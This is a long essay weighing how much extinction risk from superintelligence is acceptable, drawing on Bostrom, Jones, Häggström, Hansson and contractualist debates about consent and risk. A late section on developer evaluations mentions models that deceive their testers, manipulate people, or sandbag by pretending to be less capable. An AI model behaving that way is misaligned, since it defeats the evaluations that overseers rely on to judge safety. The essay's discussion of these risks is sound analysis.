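Bostrom concentrates on longer life, but many people expect AI mainly to make them richer. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that how long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, and that the planner can accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

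In a simple version of Jones's model, suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, and a year of life is now worth six times a person's annual consumption. The planner should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because another year of growth is then no longer worth the risk. Here γ measures diminishing returns to consumption, not to years of life.

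| Returns to consumption | How long to run the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 years | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 years | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 years | 2% |

With γ = 1, doubling consumption is always worth the same amount, so the planner accepts a one-in-three risk to make people 55 times richer. With γ = 2, wealth can improve a year of life only up to a limit. In this example, even infinite consumption would make a year only a sixth better, which could justify a risk of at most 14%. If AI also doubled the length of people's lives, the highest justifiable risk would rise to 57%, because each additional year is as valuable as the others. Someone who thinks AI will bring wealth but not much longer life should therefore accept far less risk than Bostrom's main figures suggest.

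In 2025, Jones asked how much society should spend to reduce the danger. He starts with what people already pay to avoid small risks of death. At the common estimate of about $10 million for each life saved, removing a 1% risk of dying from AI would be worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's annual output per person. This argument doesn't require counting future generations. But whether the money is well spent depends on how much it reduces the risk, which is as hard to estimate for safety spending as for a pause.

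### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström illustrates the case against running such risks with a taxi journey. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. He compares this with OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5, which was still in the future when he wrote.

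A passenger doesn't have to be risk-averse to refuse the driver. Someone with 40 years left loses almost five months of life on average by accepting a 1% risk of death. To save five minutes, a risk-neutral passenger should accept a risk of at most about one in 4 million. The taxi and the surgery therefore lead to opposite conclusions mainly because one offers five minutes and the other offers years. Häggström agrees that a new AI system could do far more good than a quicker taxi ride. But he points out that it also endangers 8 billion people rather than four, that nobody has reliable estimates of the risk, and that those people, unlike the taxi passengers, haven't been asked.

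The taxi seems the better comparison for the release of a single product. GPT-5 would not itself have given anyone 1,400 years of life, though it might have been a step toward a system that could. Anyone who justifies a particular release by the benefit Bostrom describes has to show how much that release contributes to the benefit and what would be lost by releasing later.

Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", a term the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2023 for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, reasoning that the hope of AI saving us from the many other threats we face is worth that much risk. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but it is far below the present risk, which he estimates at well over 10%.

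Aaronson's limit of 2% is very strict if only one's own life expectancy matters. A risk-neutral person with 40 years left would accept a 2% risk of death for ten more months of life. The limit makes more sense if extinction is much worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. In that case, the decision also depends on how much AI would reduce other threats. If those threats had a 10% chance of ending humanity and AI would halve it, taking a 2% risk would improve humanity's chance of survival, but not if AI would only reduce the threat to 9%.

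Häggström warns against applying the same limit separately to each new AI system. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would seem acceptable for GPT-6 and every competitor's system too. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

The risks from successive releases may not be independent. If the danger depends on some fact about AI that we don't yet know, surviving the first ten releases is some evidence that the next will be safe. But more capable systems may be dangerous in ways that earlier ones were not, so a good record gives limited reassurance. In either case, a limit on risk is useful only if it applies to the whole series of releases.

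The same point applies to Bostrom's go/no-go model, which assumes a single launch. If people had to survive ten launches, each with a 20% risk, before they could have 1,400-year lives, the total risk would be 89%. That is below the risk-neutral threshold but above the maximum of 83% that someone with r(p) = p² would accept.

### Future people and what people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom's paper for leaving out future generations. He has long admired Bostrom, whose earlier work helped persuade many people to take those generations' interests seriously, and the omission dismays him. Bostrom can reply that he is only working out what one moral view implies, but Häggström thinks this defence is too easy, because Bostrom chose which view to publish on first, and policy-makers may read the paper as advice to hurry.

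Bostrom's way of counting also doesn't distinguish between a risk to everyone and certain death for some. A reader pointed out that a 97% chance of killing everyone has the same effect on life expectancy as certainly killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, but it is arguably better if we care at all about future generations, because the survivors could have children. Bostrom replied that choosing victims at random would leave people with radically unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to, and that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. Both replies are reasonable, but neither accounts for the children who would never be born if everyone died.

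Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom measures mostly how long and how good people's lives would be, not what they want. He expects that an ordinary person would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% risk of everyone being killed in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and people's answers to such an unfamiliar question might change on reflection. But Bostrom's comparison to surgery makes the objection hard to dismiss, because a patient is entitled to refuse an operation that would raise her life expectancy. Overriding her for her own good would be paternalism, which Häggström rejects here.

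Bostrom considers some of the ways people care about others. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but grandchildren may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. Häggström notes that this covers only concern for people alive today. Some people also want humanity to continue after they die, and concern for grandparents can't offset that wish.

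In the comments under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to a reader who had made similar objections. He said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it might be one part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to examine the parts one at a time. He agreed that people's wish for the world not to end matters, but would deal with it in an analysis of how to minimise existential risk. He added that someone else can work out the benefits and dangers of surgery to inform the patient, who can still make the final decision.

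Another reader objected that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people. That may be true, but a government can neglect future people and still care whether there are any, just as a voter can care much more about her pension than about the year 3000 and still think extinction would be a catastrophe.

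These replies defend the paper as a study of one moral view, but not as a guide to how much risk to take, and Bostrom says it is not meant to be one. Häggström's worry about its influence may still be justified, because a policy-maker could remember only the surgery comparison and forget the most important assumption.

### Which assumptions change the answer

The table compares the main disagreements by changing one assumption at a time in Bostrom's first timing model. In every row, the risk is 50% today, and safety work removes a tenth of it each year unless the row gives a different rate. The rows for Bostrom's own assumptions and for different rates of safety progress follow his results, and the others are new calculations.

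| Assumption | Launch when the risk falls to | Years to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's own assumptions | 18.6% | 9.4 |
| Each person has r(p) = p² | 18.5% | 9.4 |
| People have 60 years left after a launch, not 1,400 | 6.4% | 19.5 |
| Death rates before the launch fall by 90% | 1.7% | 32 |
| Safety work removes half the risk each year | 3.4% | 3.9 |
| Safety work removes 1% of the risk each year | 69% (already below this) | 0 |
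| Only humanity's survival counts | 0.9% | 38 |

How much existing people would benefit depends partly on whether superintelligence discovers how to stop ageing, and whether the treatments work and reach them in time. Bostrom considers his figure of a 1,400-year life expectancy conservative because it ignores more radical possibilities, such as uploading minds to computers. But his calculation assumes that everyone gets the benefit. If only half of humanity received treatment and the other half gained nothing, life expectancy after a launch would average 720 years. That would make little difference to a risk-neutral threshold, but it would matter a great deal to the people who had been put at risk without benefiting.

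The baseline is what would happen to people without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, but he also models the possibility that ordinary medicine or more limited AI could extend life, without estimating how likely that is. If we expected such treatments within a few years, few people would die because of the wait, and we could insist on a much safer launch. The baseline could also get worse, since weaker AI systems might help people make biological weapons or start wars. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI would more likely be an increase.

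The benefit of waiting depends on how much safer AI becomes in that time. On Bostrom's assumptions, even a 50% risk of catastrophe doesn't justify delay if the risk falls by 1% a year, but it justifies a delay of more than nine years if the risk falls by 10% a year. Slow progress in alignment research is therefore a reason to oppose a pause that makes sense on his model, though it would be a very uncomfortable reason to launch a system that is as likely as not to kill everyone.

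The last row replaces existing people's years of life with humanity's chance of surviving to have a long future. It assumes that this future would be good and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity. Individual deaths no longer count against delay, so it is worth waiting until the risk from AI is below 1%. Bostrom had similarly concluded in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely. But at the death rate he assumes, about 60% of people alive today would die during a 38-year wait.

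## Whose agreement is needed, and how AI deployment is decided now

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and here everyone is the patient. His thresholds show at most how much risk it would be in people's interest to take. They don't show whether anyone may impose a gamble on people who haven't agreed to it, even one that is good for them.

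Most people think agreement matters, even when going ahead without it has the better expected outcome. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) describes a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one repairman can fix it, and if he goes in at once he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending him in would cause 0.9 deaths on average, compared with 10 from releasing the gas. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

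### A right that would forbid ordinary life

If the repairman has a right that others not kill him, perhaps he also has a right that they not expose him to any risk of death. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether imposing even a slight probability of a harm that would violate someone's rights also violates those rights. If it does, you may not drive past your neighbour's house, and he may not heat it with coal, because the smoke slightly endangers your health. Because everyone could block everyone else, Hansson concludes that a society in which people needed each other's actual consent to every risk would come to a standstill.

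If the right applies only above a certain probability, we need a way to choose that cut-off. Hansson objects that traditional theories of rights don't provide one, so we would have to get it from somewhere else. These theories have no minimum size for a violation, since stealing a pin violates the owner's rights as surely as stealing a car. Hansson does accept that a small chance of a large harm need not be treated like a small harm.

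Asking what people would agree to under ideal conditions does not help much either. People who weigh risks differently would not all agree, as the dispute between Harsanyi and Rawls illustrates. If we assume they all weigh risks the same way, they will agree, but then the assumption determines the answer and their agreement adds nothing. Buchak's argument from the veil of ignorance is open to this objection, because the people behind her veil agree only after she gives them all the same attitude to risk.

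Hansson therefore starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions and asks what can override it. A greater benefit to somebody else is not enough, because we could then endanger one person whenever another gained more. Requiring a greater benefit to the person exposed would rule out nearly all traffic, since most drivers who endanger her do her no good. But she may benefit from a system in which everyone drives and bears the danger. She may also benefit from a longer chain of exchanges, in which she lives near a factory whose products she never buys but buys products made in a factory near somebody else.

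Such a system could still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in safety and takes most of the gains. He therefore proposes that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable system of sharing risks that benefits her.

The deployment of powerful AI is difficult to fit into such a system. Drivers endanger each other, but hardly anyone who bears the risk from an AI company can impose a similar risk in return. The company would have to make up for this by sharing the benefits with everyone it put at risk. Exchanges of risk also take time to even out. Someone who bears more than her share this year may bear less next year, but that could not happen after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

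Hansson presents his rule as preliminary, and it is vague about what counts as equitable. Its main effect is that a developer must give reasons for exposing Ms Smith to the risk, whereas ordinary risk analysis requires only reasons for accepting the risk.

### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, also requires that actions be justified to each person. It holds that an action is right if and only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's complaint counts separately, so no number of small complaints can outweigh a large one. If we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a headache, we must save Ann.

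When we don't know who will suffer, contractualists disagree about what a complaint is. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the disagreement with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

- **Vaccine 1** saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- **Vaccine 2** gives each child a separate 99.9% chance of full recovery. For the rest it fails completely, and they die.
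- **Vaccine 3** fully cures 999,000 children and fails for the other 1,000. Because the failure depends on their genes, we already know which children they are.

Ex post contractualists look at what will happen to people. Under Vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. That child has a stronger complaint than any child who loses the use of a leg, so we should choose Vaccine 1. Ex ante contractualists, including Frick, discount each complaint by how unlikely the harm was when we chose. A 0.1% chance of death is then a smaller complaint than certain paralysis, so we should choose Vaccine 2. (Aaron James has also defended an ex ante approach.) Both kinds of contractualist choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, because 1,000 children face certain death under Vaccine 3.

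Frick's main argument is that we would choose Vaccine 2 for any one child. If full health is worth 10 units to her, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99. Even a child with r(p) = p² would value it at 9.98. The same is true of each of the million children, so whatever happens, we can tell each child or her parents that we did what was best for her on the evidence we had.

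Rüger rejects this argument, though he finds it seductive. In one of his cases, a villain puts 26 hostages into glass boxes and makes you choose where he will shoot. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, the thicker glass stops the bullets, but splinters disfigure the people inside and lower their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. When you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, every contractualist will tell you to save her. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody, including the hostages, knows who is where. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view implies that you should let the person in the weak box die.

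Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should make this difference. He also thinks the ex ante view brings back the adding up of harms that contractualists wanted to avoid. The figures support him, since the 25 disfigurements total 12.5 units and the death is 10.

The result also depends on risk neutrality, which Frick assumes by relying on expected value. With r(p) = p², a hostage values the first option at 9.25 and the second at 9.50, so hostages this cautious would all ask you to spare the person in the weak box. An ex ante contractualist who cares about justifying her choice to each of them seems bound to do as they ask. But this doesn't answer Rüger in general, because if the injuries were slightly worse and left people at level 9, the cautious hostages would also prefer the option in which that person dies.

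Rüger's other main example is a vaccine that, like Vaccine 3, is certain to fail for 1,000 particular children. Researchers have tested everyone's genes, but a computer failure has destroyed the link between results and names. As far as anyone can tell, each child has a 99.9% chance of recovery, so Frick must permit this vaccine, but he would have to forbid it if a technician recovered the file. Rüger concludes that contractualists should adopt some amended ex post view instead. Zemeska (2025) sides with the named children, arguing that only actual people can supply the reasons that contractualism requires, so two choices with the same expected losses may need different justifications.

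### When everyone faces the same danger

In Frick's example, Vaccine 2 works or fails independently for each child. Suppose instead that it has a 99.9% chance of working for everybody and a 0.1% chance of working for nobody. Each child's prospects are unchanged, so the ex ante contractualist still chooses it. The ex post contractualist can no longer say that somebody is practically certain to die, because there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will. If she discounts the complaints in the bad outcome by its probability, she will agree with Frick. Otherwise, she must reject Vaccine 2, along with anything else that might kill someone.

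Contractualists run into trouble with AI whether or not they discount complaints by their probability. Imagine a named patient who has one year to live and whom a new AI system could cure, giving her 40 years. The system has a 1% chance of killing everyone and would benefit nobody else. If it isn't launched, the patient loses 38.6 years in expectation. If it is, a child with 70 years left loses 0.7 of a year in expectation, and hardly anyone loses more. A contractualist who discounts complaints and never adds them up across people must launch the system, although 80 million people would die on average. The patient would have the stronger complaint until the risk reached about 35%. A contractualist who refuses to discount must forbid the launch even if the chance of killing everyone is one in a trillion, because the child would lose 70 years if that happened, which is more than the patient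 loses without the cure.

People plausibly have a stronger complaint against being killed than against not being saved, but at a 1% risk the complaint against being killed would have to be about 55 times as strong to change the result. It is probably better to reply that the number of people with a complaint matters when the complaints are large enough, which means giving up the strict version of contractualism.

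The same feature weakens the case for precautions. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that work to protect people in the far future from catastrophes typically gives those people only very weak claims, whether judged ex ante or ex post. People alive now often have weak claims too. If delaying an AI system lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 of them on average. But someone with 40 years left would gain only about 21 minutes of expected life, so anyone who lost half an hour of life because of the delay would have a stronger complaint.

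*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that we discount complaints by the objective risk and not by our uncertainty. In the opaque boxes case, Zeta is in the weak box whether or not anyone knows it, so her complaint would keep its full strength. That verdict seems right, but the proposal is hard to apply to AI because the developer doesn't know whether a finished system is harmless. If the system already has aims that would lead it to kill everyone, the developer's estimate of 1% mostly reflects ignorance of the system, and the proposal would apparently allow no discount. If the system is harmless, there is no complaint at all.

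Compensation can make everyday risks easier to justify, since a driver who injures someone can pay for the harm. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* covers only routine activities, which it contrasts with the large, one-off risks in Frick's examples. The restriction is sensible, because after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A developer could compensate people only in advance, which makes Hansson's requirement of a fair share relevant again.

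### The population's average attitude

These versions of contractualism barely address differences in people's attitudes to risk. In *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), Scharding objects that some people could reasonably reject the limits on risk that these theories imply. Scharding proposes calculating the population's average risk preference and permitting only risks below it.

Suppose an AI launch would either double everyone's remaining 40 years or kill everyone at once. Half the population has r(p) = p² and would accept a risk of up to 29%. The other half has r(p) = √p and would accept up to 75%. If we average these limits, society may take a risk of up to 52%. If we instead average the exponents, we get r(p) = p^1.25, and a person with that attitude would accept up to 43%. Somebody therefore has to decide what to average, and the two methods give limits nine percentage points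 apart.

The cautious half can also repeat Scharding's own objection. At a risk of 40%, they would face far more danger than they find acceptable, and it is not obvious why other people's willingness to accept that risk should make this reasonable. When people face risks separately, a society can use the average as a default and let the cautious opt out, for instance by refusing a vaccine, but nobody can opt out of a danger that would kill everyone together.

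The average does have the advantage that one very anxious person cannot prevent everyone else from benefiting. Buchak's risk principle would come closer to giving that person a veto, although only within the limits of what is reasonable. Scharding's proposal suits a risk that people take often and can reconsider, but it is less attractive when a single misjudgment by the people most willing to take risks could irreversibly harm everyone.

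### Häggström's demand for democratic consent

Häggström considers whether AI companies need informed consent from everyone whose life they put at risk, as doctors do from their patients. Requiring every person's consent would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and would have made the technological progress that has made us rich impossible. But he reports Hansson's view that anything less should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

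Häggström concludes that the medical model does not fit, but he thinks the companies still need collective consent with democratic legitimacy. Part of his reason is that even success would transform people's lives, by disrupting every part of the labour market and changing society in ways they have not chosen. He wants elections in which the risks of AI are a central issue and voters are well informed about them, and says we have neither. In his reply to Bostrom, he says it is reasonable to ask for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

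#### Majorities and minorities

People who lose a majority vote have not consented to the result. Democracies accept this for taxes and roads, where the losers can campaign to reverse the decision and will probably win other votes. A minority that loses a vote about risking extinction may get no chance to do either.

Voters may also differ in what they stand to lose. Suppose a launch has a 30% risk of killing everyone and would otherwise add 20 years to each person's life. The launch would raise life expectancy for people who have less than about 47 years left, roughly everyone over 30. If people voted only to live longer, most adults would vote in favour, and the losers would include all children, who cannot vote. Requiring two-thirds or three-quarters of the vote would not necessarily protect them.

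This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a vote is enough to make a risk acceptable, but a weaker objection to Häggström, who asks for consent as a minimum. Winning a vote would at least require persuading people who care about their children, whereas a company can now launch without persuading anyone outside it. Who writes the question also matters, because a public that can only accept or refuse a finished proposal has less influence than one that can ask for a slower or safer version.

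#### Refusal has victims too

People who would die without AI have not consented to a delay. In a passage Häggström quotes, Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million people a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive, which is well below the death rate Bostrom's timing model assumes. If superintelligence would have saved all of them immediately, a year's delay to hold a vote would lead to as many deaths on average as a 0.8% risk of extinction. Counting only people alive now, the delay therefore saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

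Hansson's right protects people against risks that other people's actions create. If an old man dies of heart disease while a company waits, the company has not put him at risk, so on this view the launch needs a justification that the delay does not. Ethicists have long disagreed about whether his death should count for less, and a utilitarian will say that it shouldn't. But even a utilitarian has to admit that a refusal is easier to correct than a launch. Voters who reject a launch this year can approve it next year, although that will be too late for people who die in the meantime.

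#### Rivals who may go ahead anyway

Häggström thinks AI companies continue partly because they believe somebody else will build the technology if they don't. He quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Another reason is that each company trusts itself more than the others. DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI.

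Häggström replies that explaining behaviour does not excuse it, and likens the companies to people who always choose the selfish move in a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is fair if each company would prefer that everyone stop, but it doesn't show what one company should do if the others won't stop. Suppose a rival will launch a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe if you don't launch yours, which has a 10% risk. If launching yours would prevent the rival's launch, it halves the risk. If the rival would launch anyway and the two risks are independent, launching yours raises the total risk to 28%.

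The argument from rivals therefore works only for a company that can stop its rivals from releasing their own systems, and releasing a product rarely does that. The argument also makes self-deception easy, because two companies may each believe that their own system is the safer one, and at most one of them is right. If the argument is sound, a company could present it to the public. People might well agree to a 10% risk to escape a 20% risk, but a company that decides for them doesn't know whether they would.

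Häggström responds to the claim that China would simply take over by arguing that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be keener than American ones to destroy the world. This is true, but Chinese leaders might misjudge the risk, as he thinks American companies have. He wants strict regulation in the United States followed by binding international agreements, and grants that neither will be easy.

### What polls can tell us

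Häggström believes that, at least in Western countries, a silent majority wants to slow the race to superintelligence. He cites a 2023 article about American opinion and a 2025 one about British opinion. If he is right, the companies would have trouble winning the sort of vote he proposes.

But someone who wants stricter rules or slower progress has not said how much risk she would accept. To compare public opinion with Aaronson's limit of 2%, a survey would have to state a probability of catastrophe and a benefit, and vary both. It would also have to specify whether the risk came from a single system or from the whole development of AI. The wording would probably matter a great deal, since respondents might react very differently to a 1% risk of extinction than to the same risk described as an average of 80 million deaths.

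Even a well-designed survey would not amount to consent. Respondents don't have to live with the result of their answers, and many will be hearing about the question for the first time. Surveys are more useful for testing what companies and philosophers assume about people, including Häggström's guess that the average person would be outraged at a 1% risk.

### How developers decide

Scientists have risked everyone's lives without permission before. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought this very unlikely, and three of them studied the problem. Their report, which Häggström cites in a version dated 1946, the year after the first test, supports the majority view but ends by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which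 concludes that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks need more research. The people in charge went ahead with both the nuclear test and the release of GPT-4.

The leaders of the wartime project could not have held a vote because it was secret, but AI companies work in public and don't have that excuse. Their leaders have also publicly acknowledged the danger. Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk at 10% to 25% in a 2023 interview.

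Figures like Amodei's do not decide what a company releases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it introduced in 2023, rates each model's abilities in four areas:

- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion
- autonomy, including the ability to do AI research

Each of the four areas gets a level of Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the highest of these becomes the model's overall level. The company's own rules then determine what it may do with the model.

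In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with restricted access after rating it Critical for cybersecurity, and it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions show that a company will sometimes give up sales for safety, but OpenAI itself set the risk levels, applied them and chose the response. A Critical rating describes what a model can do. Estimating the probability of catastrophe also requires knowing how likely the model is to misbehave, how likely people are to misuse it, and how well the restrictions work.

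Restricted access mainly guards against misuse by customers. It protects less against a model that is dangerous in itself, because the company has to run the model to test it. Häggström points out that testers may be exposed to a model before anyone has established that it isn't skilled at manipulating people. Even if the company doesn't release the model, people outside the company remain at risk as long as its staff use it.

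Besides the problem of models that deceive their testers, Häggström notes that no finite set of tests can cover everything users will ask a model to do. People kept discovering new abilities in leading models for many months after their release. He adds that OpenAI's 2025 framework update listed sandbagging, in which a model pretends to be less capable than it is, among the abilities the company was still looking for ways to test. If the public agreed to a launch because the model had passed its tests, it would be relying on evidence that the developer itself considers incomplete.

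Anthropic's policy of February 2026 made pausing depend on the company's lead over its competitors. This is reasonable on the argument from rivals, since a company that is well ahead can stop for a while without losing its position, while a company that is level with its rivals may achieve little by stopping alone. But the policy is odd from the point of view of someone at risk. If a system has a 10% chance of killing her, that chance is no smaller because another company is close behind, yet the competitor's progress can decide whether the developer pauses.

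The policy would also work poorly if every company adopted it. Only the leader would ever have a reason to pause, and only until its rivals caught up. A company six months ahead could stop for at most about six months, even if it needed longer to make its system safe. Hansson's rule and Häggström's proposal both judge a launch by its effect on the people exposed, so a developer could not justify a risk under either one just by showing that it is no worse than the risks its competitors take.

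An outside auditor could check whether a company had followed its own rules and described its tests honestly, which would be a real improvement on trusting the company's word. But unless the auditor can stop a launch, the company still decides whether to go ahead, even if audits are required. And just as a hospital inspector can't consent to a patient's operation, an auditor can't consent on behalf of the people at risk.

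### Limits on risk in other industries

Other dangerous industries work to numerical limits. Hansson reports that a risk of death is usually proposed to become a concern at one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that proposals above one in 10,000 are hard to find. He stresses that people accepting these levels of risk doesn't make them acceptable. Aaronson's 2% is 200 times higher than one in 10,000, and the lower end of Amodei's range is 1,000 times higher.

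Regulators also limit the probability of accidents. In Europe and the United States, they expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight. The US nuclear regulator's guideline for damage to a reactor's core is a probability of one in 10,000 a year. With 400 reactors, that would allow one such accident every 25 years on average, though most of the radiation might stay inside the plant.

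We can't simply apply these limits to extinction. Allowing each person a one-in-a-million risk of death per year would also allow a one-in-a-million chance each year that everyone dies together. Some would think that too lenient, since it ignores everything extinction would destroy besides the lives of existing people. Rules that tighten with the number of deaths would instead be extremely strict. Suppose a rule allows accidents that kill at least 100 people once in 10,000 years, and the limit falls with the square of the number killed. For 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about one in 60 billion billion a year.

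No human activity could be shown to meet such a standard. Häggström suggests that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, just as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. He thinks the chance is greater than one in 10³⁰, but nobody could say by how much. A limit that strict would therefore bring back Hansson's original problem, because it might forbid people to leave the house.

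Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly before a launch that the risk is small. Aircraft makers already have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a new design. They can measure how often parts fail and add a backup system where one is not enough. Toxicologists face a harder task. Hansson estimates that even the best studies can miss a substance that kills one person in 100. Toxicologists can allow for this by setting the permitted dose far below the lowest dose known to do harm, perhaps by a factor of 1,000. It is unclear what the equivalent safety margin would be for an AI system, whose abilities are not measured in doses and may be discovered only after its release.

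A very low estimate would also be hard to believe. Hansson says that for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a developer calculates that its system has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation is wrong and the true risk is 10%, the risk to the public is about one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the developer's figure.
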